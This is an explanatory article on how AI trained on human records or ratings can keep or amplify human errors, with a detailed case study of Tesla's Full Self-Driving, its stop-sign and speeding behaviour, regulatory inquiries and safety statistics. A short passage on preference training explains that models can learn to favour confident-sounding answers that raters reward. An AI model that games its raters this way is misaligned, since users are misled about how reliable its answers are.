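# AI systems that learn the human flaws they were meant to remove

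## What is promised, how the systems learn, and which human errors survive training

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or assist decisions that people used to make alone, such as when to brake, whom to interview, which posts to delete and which patient a doctor should see first. The usual argument for the change is that people have some weakness the software lacks, such as getting tired, holding prejudices, or judging the same case differently on different days. Such an argument is called a deployment rationale. But many of these systems learn from records of what people did or from people's ratings of the system's output. If those records or ratings contain the weakness, training can pass it on to the system as an inherited flaw.

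Whether a human error survives training depends on the kind of error and how the system learns. Some errors disappear almost automatically when software learns from many people, while others stay the same or grow.

### The promise

In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2019) argued that most human error is random variation, which he called noise. People respond differently when shown the same thing twice. Programs do not, so he advised replacing people with algorithms "whenever possible", even where the algorithm is mediocre. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2022) made a similar case for using algorithms in government agencies. He argued that algorithms eliminate noise and can reduce bias, but can also perpetuate discrimination if discrimination has tainted their inputs or the thing they predict.

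Self-driving cars are meant to remove human carelessness. The roboticist Brooks, who doubts the industry's forecasts, wrote in 2018 that their great promise had been an end to traffic deaths. In hiring, the flaw to be removed is prejudice. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes a promise that AI will rid decisions of bias, and lists the screening of job applicants among AI's current uses. Emergency triage, where a nurse gives each arriving patient an urgency score, is open to the complaint that human judgment is inconsistent. *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (Newell, 2021) illustrates that complaint with doctors whose diagnoses differ only because of the time of day or the day of the week.

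Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stated in November 2026 that its newer AI systems for content moderation make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when they act against violating posts, and find 10 percent more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that statement alongside complaints from Meta employees, who told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), Meta had switched from Google's Gemini to its own model, which it trained on the decisions of human moderators, the same people it was meant to improve on.

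### Imitation learning

Imitation learning means training a system to output what people did or decided in the same situation. Its simplest variety, behaviour cloning, works like this:

1. Engineers record situations together with what a person did in each. For a car, the situation might be the camera images and the current speed, and the action the position of the pedals and the wheel. For a moderation filter, it is a post and a moderator's verdict.
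2. They set up a model, in effect a very large adjustable formula, that takes in a situation and gives out a probability for each possible action.
3. For each recorded example they compare those probabilities with what the person did, and adjust the formula slightly so that the recorded action becomes more probable. They repeat this over a great many examples.
4. In use, the model receives a new situation and the software turns its probabilities into one action. It can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can take the likeliest action every time.

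None of these steps checks whether the person acted well. The recorded action is the training target, which is what the model learns to predict, and the model does best when its probabilities match the proportions in the record. If moderators deleted 70 percent of posts of a certain type, a perfectly trained model gives deletion a probability of 70 percent for that type, whatever the written rules required. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) similarly notes that people demonstrating physical tasks overshoot turns and hesitate, and that these flaws can make even a perfect copy of them perform worse.

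Engineers can sometimes choose another target. A triage system could learn to predict the nurse's urgency score or whether the patient later needed intensive care. If the target is the nurse's score, every error the nurse made counts as a right answer.

### Preference training

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, begin with imitation too. The situation is a stretch of text and the action is the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually add preference training, which produces outputs that human raters prefer:

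1. The model generates two or more answers to the same request.
2. A rater marks the better one.
3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a number. They fit it so that the wider the gap between two answers' numbers, the more likely it is that raters chose the higher one.
4. They adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher numbers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

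Raters may work from written instructions, but the reward model is trained only on their choices. If they favour accurate answers but are also swayed by a confident tone, the model will give higher numbers for both. The fourth step then trains the system to produce answers that get high numbers, which can amplify a bias the raters share.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues stress that the people whose preferences guide this training have implicit biases. They also point to evidence that the training reduces open bias but leaves hidden bias unchanged. In one experiment they cite, models described African Americans positively when asked directly, but assigned lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard English who had said the same thing.

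### Random and systematic error

Human error has a random part and a systematic part, which behave very differently in training. Random error varies from one judge or occasion to the next and cancels out on average. Most judges share the same systematic error, so averaging does not remove it.

Suppose a judge's score for a case misses the true value by b + e, where b is a fixed lean and e is a random amount that averages zero. The square of the miss is b² + 2be + e². Over many cases the middle term averages to zero, and the average of e² is the variance of the random part. That leaves

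mean squared error = (systematic error)² + variance.

Suppose all recruiters scoring applicants have the same bias of 5 points against members of some group, and each also adds random error with a standard deviation of 10. For applicants from that group, one recruiter's mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the random error, or 25 + 100 = 125. If several recruiters score the same applicant independently, the variance of their average score is 100 divided by the number of recruiters. A model that learns the average of all recruiters ideally has no random error left.

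| Who scores the applicant | Squared lean | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Average of 4 recruiters | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Average of 100 recruiters | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| Model of the recruiters' average | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The model's squared error is 80 percent lower than any recruiter's. All of the remaining error comes from the bias the recruiters share, which training did not change.

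Its effect on individual applicants does change, though. Say the employer interviews everyone who scores above a pass mark, and that the random errors follow the usual bell curve. An applicant whose true merit is 2 points above the mark gets past a single recruiter about 58 percent of the time if she is outside the group and about 38 percent if she belongs to it. The model always passes her if she is outside the group and always rejects her if she belongs to it. For applicants 10 points above the mark, the recruiter's rates are 84 and 69 percent, and the model passes both. If merit is spread evenly around the mark, the group loses the same total number of interviews either way, but with the model the whole loss falls on members less than 5 points above the mark. They could once have tried another recruiter and been luckier, but they can't if every employer uses the same model.

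### Models that outperformed their judges

Psychologists found the useful half of this result more than fifty years ago. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used data on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated each patient from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared both the psychologist's ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

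The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the truth (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the typical formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the formulas on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons.

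His algebra shows why. A formula's correlation with the truth is the product of two numbers: how closely the psychologist's weights agree with the best possible weights (0.68 on average), and how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis (0.46). The product is 0.31. For the psychologist's own judgments, this is multiplied by 0.77, because people do not follow their own formula consistently. Insights that a weighted sum cannot express then add about 0.05, which brings the result close to the observed 0.28. In this task, then, inconsistency lowered the psychologists' accuracy more than the extra insight raised it.

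The gain was small, and the same data show the limits of imitation. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings gave 0.35, better than the typical formula, because averaging also cancels individual quirks. A formula fitted to that average gave 0.33, but a weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46. Most of the gap between 0.33 and 0.46 looks like systematic error, since the psychologists as a group gave the scores the wrong weights. Goldberg quoted Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who had warned in a 1965 discussion of personnel decisions that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of them will weigh it wrongly too.

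Robyn Dawes found the same pattern in graduate admissions in 1971 and described the study again eight years later in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Faculty at the University of Oregon's psychology department rated 111 students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ratings, but that comparison covered only 23 students because the committee's rating scale had changed. Predictions from a model of the committee correlated 0.25 with the later ratings.

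Dawes then tried formulas with random weights, constrained only to point in the right direction, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour. They averaged 0.39, and equal weights reached 0.48. In Goldberg's task too, random weights (0.30) did about as well as the psychologists' own (0.31). So a model of a judge may outperform the judge simply by being consistent, with little help from the judge's expertise. Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers predicted bankruptcies slightly better than models of them did (74 against 72 percent correct), but Goldberg reversed that result by rescaling the financial ratios.

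Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found that small, readable formulas could reproduce the decisions of individual magistrate judges. This suggests that imitation is feasible in court, but it doesn't show whether imitation would improve the decisions.

### Chess players and simulated experts

Modern systems learn from thousands or millions of people at once. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects error by training models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in a game's written record. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300 and a third from players rated up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against a chess program to measure its rating.

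The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how the software uses its probabilities to choose a move. At temperature 1 it draws moves in proportion to their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, a model used this way can never outperform the best of the players it learned from, because its performance is just their average. Near temperature 0 it almost always chooses the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. At that temperature, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at about 1500. Weak players blunder in different ways, so each particular blunder gets few votes. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious damage.

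The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the games in that set differing less from one another, so that a vote could cancel fewer errors. They also caution that the effect only removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each had only 20 percent of the facts right, a model trained on their writing answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. For any given fact, about 20 experts give the correct answer while the rest scatter across many wrong ones, so the correct answer is usually the most common.

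That arithmetic works only if errors are independent. As Abreu and colleagues note, real non-experts often share misconceptions, and then the misconception wins the vote. They found that if experts write mostly about what they know, true answers still dominate the record, and models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1 percent of the facts. This condition is plausible for text on the internet, where lawyers write more about law than chemists do, but less plausible for a fleet of cars, which records whoever happens to drive past.

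Engineers can try to identify the more skilled demonstrators. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) reports a method that estimates each demonstrator's skill on a scale from 0 to 1. When skill ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When all the demonstrators were poor, between 0.05 and 0.15, the errors rose to around 0.1 on most tasks. In those cases, only 43 to 78 percent of the demonstrations that the software labelled good in its first stage were actually good. A later stage corrected many of these mistakes.

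In another approach, from *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), a robot infers what its teacher meant to do from what the teacher did. This should help with slips, but it seems less likely to help with habits, because a driver who habitually rolls through a stop sign means to do so.

### When a common habit becomes a rule

The majority vote that helps a chess model can make a shared bad habit worse. Suppose that 95 of 100 drivers roll slowly through a stop sign and 5 come to a full stop, as the law requires. A model trained well to imitate them gives rolling a probability of 95 percent. If the software draws actions in proportion to their probabilities, the car rolls through 95 times in 100, like the drivers. If it always picks the most likely action, the car rolls through every time.

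The change is larger when the majority is narrow. A habit shared by 55 percent of drivers also becomes what the system does 100 percent of the time, while a habit shared by 40 percent disappears if the other 60 percent all drive correctly. Some systems predict a number, such as a speed. If their training minimises squared error, the best prediction is the average. If 95 drivers crossed the line at 5 miles per hour and 5 stopped, the car would cross at 4.75 miles per hour every time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and vehicles, lists this averaging of distinct strategies as a separate source of error.

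### What can happen to a human flaw

Training can remove, keep or enlarge the human flaw cited as a reason for deploying a system. Finding out which has happened requires measuring that flaw in the system and comparing it with a human baseline, which is the measured performance, on comparable cases, of the people or process the system replaces. A total error count is not enough. The recruiters' model cut total error by 80 percent but kept all of the recruiters' bias, and Meta's figure of 13 percent fewer mistakes is also a total.

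When a system learns from many people, their random errors normally disappear. Changing the training target can remove systematic errors too. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) describes a bail algorithm, developed by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, that learned from what released defendants went on to do. Judges did badly with the highest-risk defendants because they gave too much weight to the current charge, and the algorithm did not copy this error. According to the same account, the strictest judges could have kept the existing reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2 percent as many people if they had been strict only with the riskiest defendants. The training target was still incomplete, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

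A flaw stays the same size when judges share it and the system reproduces their average, as with the recruiters. It grows when the software turns a tendency into a rule, as at the stop sign, or when preference training pushes the system towards what raters already tend to prefer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that studies of language models typically find stronger biases in the models than in the training data or the people who produced it. Their short commentary, which argues for regulation, bases this claim on five earlier studies, two of which Lehr and Banaji co-wrote. The claim depends on those studies, which cover different biases and use different tests.

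A system can also have a new flaw, an error that the people it replaces did not make or made much less often. Imitation is known to produce such flaws. Competent drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A model that makes a small steering error can end up in a position it has hardly any data about, where its next error is likely to be bigger. *Physical AI* warns that a low error rate in copying recorded actions therefore does not guarantee success on the road. One remedy is to let the system act, record the situations it gets into, and have an expert supply the right action for those.

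## Tesla's driver assistance in the United States: stop signs learned from human drivers

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. Tesla wants to use the same technology in driverless cars, and it argues for them by pointing to human weaknesses. In February 2026 Lars Moravy, the company's vice president of vehicle engineering, told US senators that a computer driver "doesn't sleep, doesn't blink and doesn't get tired", according to Highways News' *Waymo and Tesla defend AV safety record as US Congress examines standards*.

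Those are all failures of attention, but people also roll through stop signs and exceed speed limits when they are alert. Tesla now trains its software on recordings of people driving.

### Where the 94 percent figure comes from

For years, advocates of automated driving relied on the claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, stated on its web page about automated vehicles that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". Vice's *famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong* reproduces the passage.

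The number comes from a survey that NHTSA ran from 2005 to 2007. Investigators monitored police and ambulance radio, drove to crashes and interviewed the people involved while the cars were still there. According to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had been sent, and at least one car, van or light truck needed towing. The survey therefore missed crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and exhausted drivers are probably most common.

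For each crash, the investigators identified the event that made it imminent and the immediate reason for that event, which they called the critical reason. This is often the last failure in the chain of events leading to the crash. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), they assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent, with the rest unknown. The sample of 5,470 crashes represented about 2.2 million nationwide. The fact sheet warns against treating the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

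One of the survey's examples shows why the warning matters. A pickup truck lost control in heavy rain on a curving urban highway as its driver accelerated to pass a minivan. The road narrowed there from four lanes to three, and the truck's rear tyres had almost no tread left. The investigators noted the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but they recorded the critical reason as a driver's decision error, going too fast for the conditions. The crash counts towards the 94 percent, though better tyres might have prevented it.

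Jennifer Homendy campaigned against the statistic as chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport disasters. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she objected that it excused road designers, carmakers and regulators, and that supporters of automated vehicles had used it to argue that their cars would fix the problem. NHTSA removed the figure in January 2022, days after she criticised it in another interview.

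Even if every critical reason were a true cause, automation would not prevent 94 percent of crashes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, sorted the driver errors in more than 5,000 of the survey's case files by type. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reports that failures to see or notice something were the only driver error in 23 percent of crashes, and that drivers who were drunk, ill or asleep accounted for another 10 percent. The researchers assumed that self-driving cars with perfect sensors would prevent all of these, about a third of the total. The other two-thirds might still happen if the cars made the same decisions about risk as people do. Planning errors, such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40 percent of crashes.

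Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, replied that the study had wrongly assumed limits on what automated cars could prevent, according to Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Would Only Prevent a Third of America's Crashes, Study Finds*. The objection has some force, because a computer may well judge gaps and swerve better than a person, and the one-third estimate leaves that out. The objection is weaker for speeding, because a car's speed depends on what its makers programmed or trained it to do.

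### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

Tesla first gave its cars a human habit on purpose. On 20 October 2020 it sent a software update to a limited group of customers who were testing FSD. The update contained a feature called "rolling stop", which let a car pass a stop sign without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, lists seven conditions:

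1. The feature was on in the car's FSD settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, a junction where traffic from every direction has to stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h).
4. The system detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility on the approach was good enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

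The car went through the stop sign at 0.1 to 5.6 miles per hour if all seven conditions held, and otherwise stopped completely.

A careful driver who breaks the law at an empty crossing does roughly the same thing. Engineers had written this habit as a rule, so no training was needed to produce it, and it was easy to find and remove. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 cars, and switched the feature off with another software update. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, Tesla calls the recall proactive and says it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

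### The rolling stop that version 12 learned

In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, broadcast a test drive of version 12 of the company's driver assistance software. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written driving code, including explicit instructions for roundabouts, while version 12 had almost none. According to Musk, no line of code made the car stop at a stop sign or give cyclists room. A neural network had learned to drive by imitating Tesla drivers, using video recorded by their cars on the road.

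At one junction during the broadcast, the car slowed for a stop sign, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team and was sitting beside Musk, said that in data Tesla had analysed, only 0.5 percent of people actually stopped at stop signs. Musk said the company had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted.

Nineteen months after the recall, a Tesla was filmed doing what the recall was meant to end, but this time the behavior didn't come from a rule that could be deleted. One junction doesn't show how often version 12 did this, but it is what imitation would produce, and Tesla says it had to train the car against the habit. The 0.5 percent figure describes drivers of Teslas, and it depends on how strictly one defines a stop. A driver who slows to half a mile per hour, looks both ways and goes on has not stopped,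 though many people would say he had.

### What choosing the examples can fix

Musk did not explain in his remark how Tesla did the extra training. Engineers who work with recorded driving can use two standard methods. They can keep only the clips that show the behaviour they want (selection), or they can give each good clip more influence on the model during training (reweighting).

Take 1,000 recorded passes through stop signs. At Tesla's rate, 5 of them are full stops. A model that learns from all 1,000 equally gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 percent. If each full stop counts w times, the probability becomes

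5w / (5w + 995).

Stops and rolls carry equal total weight when w is 199. For a 99 percent probability of stopping, w has to be about 19,700. The five clips of full stops then carry 99 percent of the weight in the stop-sign data, and the model also learns whatever else was unusual about those five drives. A large fleet reduces this problem, because 0.5 percent of ten million passes is still 50,000 full stops.

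Counting each full stop 199 times does not solve a second problem, which is that drivers stop more often when there is crossing traffic. Suppose one pass in ten involves crossing traffic, and drivers stop fully in 4.1 percent of those cases and 0.1 percent of the others, which again makes 0.5 percent overall. After the weighting, the model's probability of stopping is 89 percent when there is crossing traffic and 17 percent when the junction is empty. If the software picks the most likely action, the car stops for other cars and rolls through every empty junction. The weighted totals of stops and rolls would not reveal this, because they are equal. The engineers would have to set the weights separately for empty junctions or remove the rolling clips altogether.

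Musk also said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. But choosing better drivers does little to fix the stop-sign problem, because only 0.5 percent of drivers stop fully, so nearly all the good ones roll through stop signs too.

Both tools also depend on someone noticing a habit and finding a way to detect it in the recordings. Habits that nobody looks for keep their original weight. Rolling through stop signs is easy to detect because the software can check whether the car's speed reached zero before the line. Speeding is harder because the software needs data on the limit in force, which can change with the time of day near a school.

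For an investigation in May 2026, Reuters interviewed a former self-driving engineer and nine former data labelers, who marked up good and bad driving in Tesla's video. Four former employees said that managers often started new projects after news stories or social media posts showed FSD making a mistake. Work on railway crossings began that way. Two said that each software update improved some driving behaviours and made others worse.

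Finally, reweighting good responses does little to fix perception errors. If the system mistakes a red light for a green one, it can run the light even though it has learned the right response to each color. Fixing that takes more training examples of hard-to-read signals, or better cameras.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

That distinction matters for the largest federal inquiry into how FSD obeys traffic law. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 as PE25012, and it covers about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports when the inquiry opened, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths.

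Most of the reports concern two kinds of violation. Cars went through red lights in 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports that Tesla had to file under a federal order. In another 22 reports, cars moved into oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. A smaller group of cars went straight from turn-only lanes or turned from lanes meant for going straight. Because a person is supposed to supervise FSD, NHTSA is mainly asking whether drivers had enough warning to step in.

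By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 of the mandatory crash reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a long list of questions to Tesla. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that in mid-January Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. NHTSA moved most of the deadlines to 23 February, and Tesla expected to ask for more time on the detailed incident reports. The investigation was still active in late May 2026, when Reuters counted it among four open NHTSA investigations into FSD and Tesla's older Autopilot system.

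NHTSA does not attribute any of these violations to imitation, and many of them don't look like copied habits. Some cars came to a complete stop at a red light and then drove into the junction while it was still red, which attentive drivers seldom do. Some complainants said the car had failed to detect the signal correctly or had shown the wrong colour on its screen. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A fault that recurs in one place suggests that the system had trouble with those particular lights, since a habit learned from drivers across the country should appear more widely. Driving into oncoming traffic also looks more like a new flaw than one learned from human drivers.

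Other reports are harder to classify. Some of the red-light complaints are that the car did not come to a full stop, which human drivers also fail to do, for instance before turning right. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in New Jersey involving a Model 3 with either FSD or Autopilot switched on. The fact that the car ran the stop sign does not show whether it failed to recognise the sign or recognised it and did not stop.

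Tesla's records might show whether its cars learned to roll through stop signs from human drivers. For every crash within the scope of the inquiry, NHTSA asked what the system had perceived, whether the perception was accurate, and what the car planned to do next. If a car read the sign correctly and still planned to roll through, that would suggest a learned habit or a design choice. If it never registered the sign, imitation is probably not the explanation. NHTSA also asked how many miles cars had driven with FSD on, which is needed to turn 80 reports into a rate and compare it with how often people run red lights.

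### Speeding

Speeding is more likely to be a copied habit, since so many drivers do it. Five of the former employees told Reuters that clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low priority. One said that cars often went 20 to 30 miles per hour over the limit after Tesla introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max". Another described a car going 60 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

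In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which carry passengers without anyone at the wheel, drive too fast in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. The petitioner submitted three videos as evidence. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a full investigation, and that videos from the service's launch in Austin in June 2025 had already shown cars over the limit. Tesla did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

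Imitation is only one of three possible explanations for the speeding. The network may have learned to speed from drivers who speed. Tesla may have chosen the speeding, as it chose the rolling stop, and a mode named "Mad Max" suggests that some of it was deliberate. Or the car may have misread the limit, as it might with a school-zone sign that applies only at certain hours. Tesla could retrain the network in the first case, withdraw the setting in the second, or improve how the car reads signs in the third. The second explanation raises the question of whether the software should be allowed to exceed the limit at all, which European regulators are also debating.

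### "10 times safer"

Tesla generally answers doubts about FSD by citing its crash record. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car using FSD was ten times safer, and board chair Robyn Denholm repeated the claim in November. Reuters examined the statistics behind the claim and had 11 traffic-safety researchers review the method. Ten called the result misleading marketing.

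The biggest error was that Tesla compared different kinds of crashes. For its own cars, it counted crashes in which an airbag went off. For other vehicles, it used federal figures on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, and many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison using existing federal figures for airbag crashes. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, not ten times. Two other researchers checked his calculation.

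The comparison has other faults, so Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle. Newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, so they would crash less often whoever was driving.

According to Tesla's own data, people also use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are much rarer than in town. As a hypothetical example, suppose that everyone, with or without FSD, has one crash per 3 million miles on highways and one per million miles in town. Drivers who split their miles evenly between the two would average 1.5 million miles between crashes. FSD driving that is 90 percent highway would average 2.5 million, so FSD would look 1.7 times safer even though it prevented no crashes.

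Tesla's figures compare people supervising FSD with people driving alone, although Tesla describes them as a comparison between FSD and human drivers. When a supervisor brakes in time, the software's mistake doesn't cause a crash. Drivers can also switch the system off when traffic gets complicated, and research on similar systems shows that they often do, which leaves the hardest miles out of FSD's record. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the five seconds before, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for road type.

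Tesla revised its method in November 2025 to leave out Autopilot, which is meant only for highways. It still compares crashes counted by airbag deployment with crashes counted by towing, and now claims that FSD is seven times safer, or has about 85 percent fewer crashes. Tesla also states on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make a car autonomous.

Even a reliable crash rate would not show whether the software still copies human drivers' bad habits. Tesla knew of no crashes from the programmed rolling stop, so the feature could have stayed in every car without changing the safety figures. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about the Reuters findings (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They asked the agency to make companies report miles driven, road types and traffic violations that do not end in a crash. With those figures, it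 would be possible to calculate how often a Tesla on FSD rolls through a stop sign and compare that with how often people do. Tesla already had the figure for human drivers in 2023, when Elluswamy gave his figure of 0.5 percent.

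## The European dispute over letting Tesla's system exceed speed limits

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and regulators check them afterwards. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle first, as RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explained when it approved Tesla's FSD software in April 2026. Tesla therefore had to tell European regulators in advance that it would sometimes exceed the speed limit, and give them evidence that this was safe.

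### How the EU approves technology that breaks its rules

FSD does not comply with UN Regulation 171, which sets the requirements for driver assistance systems. EU law has an exemption procedure for such cases. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, describes how it works:

1. The manufacturer must demonstrate that the new technology offers at least the same level of safety and environmental protection as the current requirements.
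2. One country's authority can approve it provisionally for that country. RDW did this for FSD on 10 April 2026. Other member states may recognise the approval if they wish.
3. For approval across the EU, the European Commission needs a weighted majority in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, where each member state has a representative.
4. If the committee agrees, the Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology. This takes around two years, and afterwards every manufacturer can use it.

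A vote on Tesla's system is therefore also a vote on what other carmakers may do. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects to the committee making this policy decision in private.

The procedure assesses overall safety, so a system could pass while speeding just as people do, provided it prevented enough crashes in other ways.

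### What Tesla asked for

In its evidence for regulators, Tesla's *Article 39*, the company describes FSD as a neural network whose learned behaviours "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla argues that such a network chooses its path by weighing probabilities, which makes it incompatible with regulations that prescribe fixed behaviour. It asked for five exemptions:

1. On motorways, the system may start manoeuvres such as lane changes itself, without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, as long as it can watch them.
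2. It may do the same on other roads.
3. It may start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention.
4. It may corner harder than the rules allow.
5. In certain cases it may raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit it has detected.

Some of the training data came from trained operators, who drove nearly 2 million miles by hand in Europe. Tesla can build good habits into this data by instructing the operators to stop at every sign and obey every speed limit.

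The fifth exemption would bring back human speeding even if the training data were perfect, because a car that matches its speed to the traffic around it copies those drivers while it is on the road.

Tesla's European cars have had two functions that can take them over the speed limit (Claims Journal, 2026). "Contextual Max Speed" adjusts to the flow of traffic, and "Speed Offset" lets the driver allow speeds above the limit. According to Traficom, the offset could be as high as 50 percent of the detected limit, which permits 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. The car doesn't always drive at that speed, because it still adapts to the situation.

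### A study of cars that were already speeding

Tesla supports the fifth request with an analysis of 708 samples of driving by its European test cars. It selected them at random, but only from moments when the car was going faster than the limit it had detected, the software had raised its maximum speed above that limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way nearby.

Tesla then dropped samples in which either the car's speed or the typical speed of nearby traffic was below 25 km/h, leaving 680. In 668 of these, or 98 percent, the car drove at or below the median speed of nearby traffic. In the other 12, it drove slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest nearby vehicle. Tesla concludes that the function does not lead to excessive speeding.

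Tesla included only samples in which the car was driving above the detected speed limit. In 668 of them, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic, so that median was also above the limit. This means the typical vehicle nearby was exceeding the detected limit in at least 98 percent of the samples. The study therefore shows that FSD exceeds the limit alongside other vehicles that are doing the same. It measures how closely the car conforms to human drivers, whose speeding is part of the standard.

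The study also cannot show how often the car speeds, because Tesla left out all driving at or below the limit. A system that exceeds the limit on 1 percent of its kilometres and one that does so on 60 percent would both score 100 percent if they always stayed at or below the median. To find out whether FSD has removed speeding, Tesla would need to measure what share of all its kilometres FSD drives above the real limit, and the same share for people on the same roads.

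Tesla presents the function as a way to correct for speed limits that the system has got wrong. If a car detects a limit of 50 on a road where the limit is 80, driving at 70 is legal and probably safer than driving at 50. But the study compares the car's speed with the detected limit, not the real one, so it cannot distinguish these corrections from speeding.

A driver picked at random is at or below the median speed about half the time, so a car that is at or below it 98 percent of the time is among the slower ones. Some of this is unavoidable, since a car stuck behind another cannot go faster than it for long. Still, the samples give no sign that FSD exaggerates the speeding of the drivers around it, which the stop-sign arithmetic suggested might happen with a system that always picks the most likely action.

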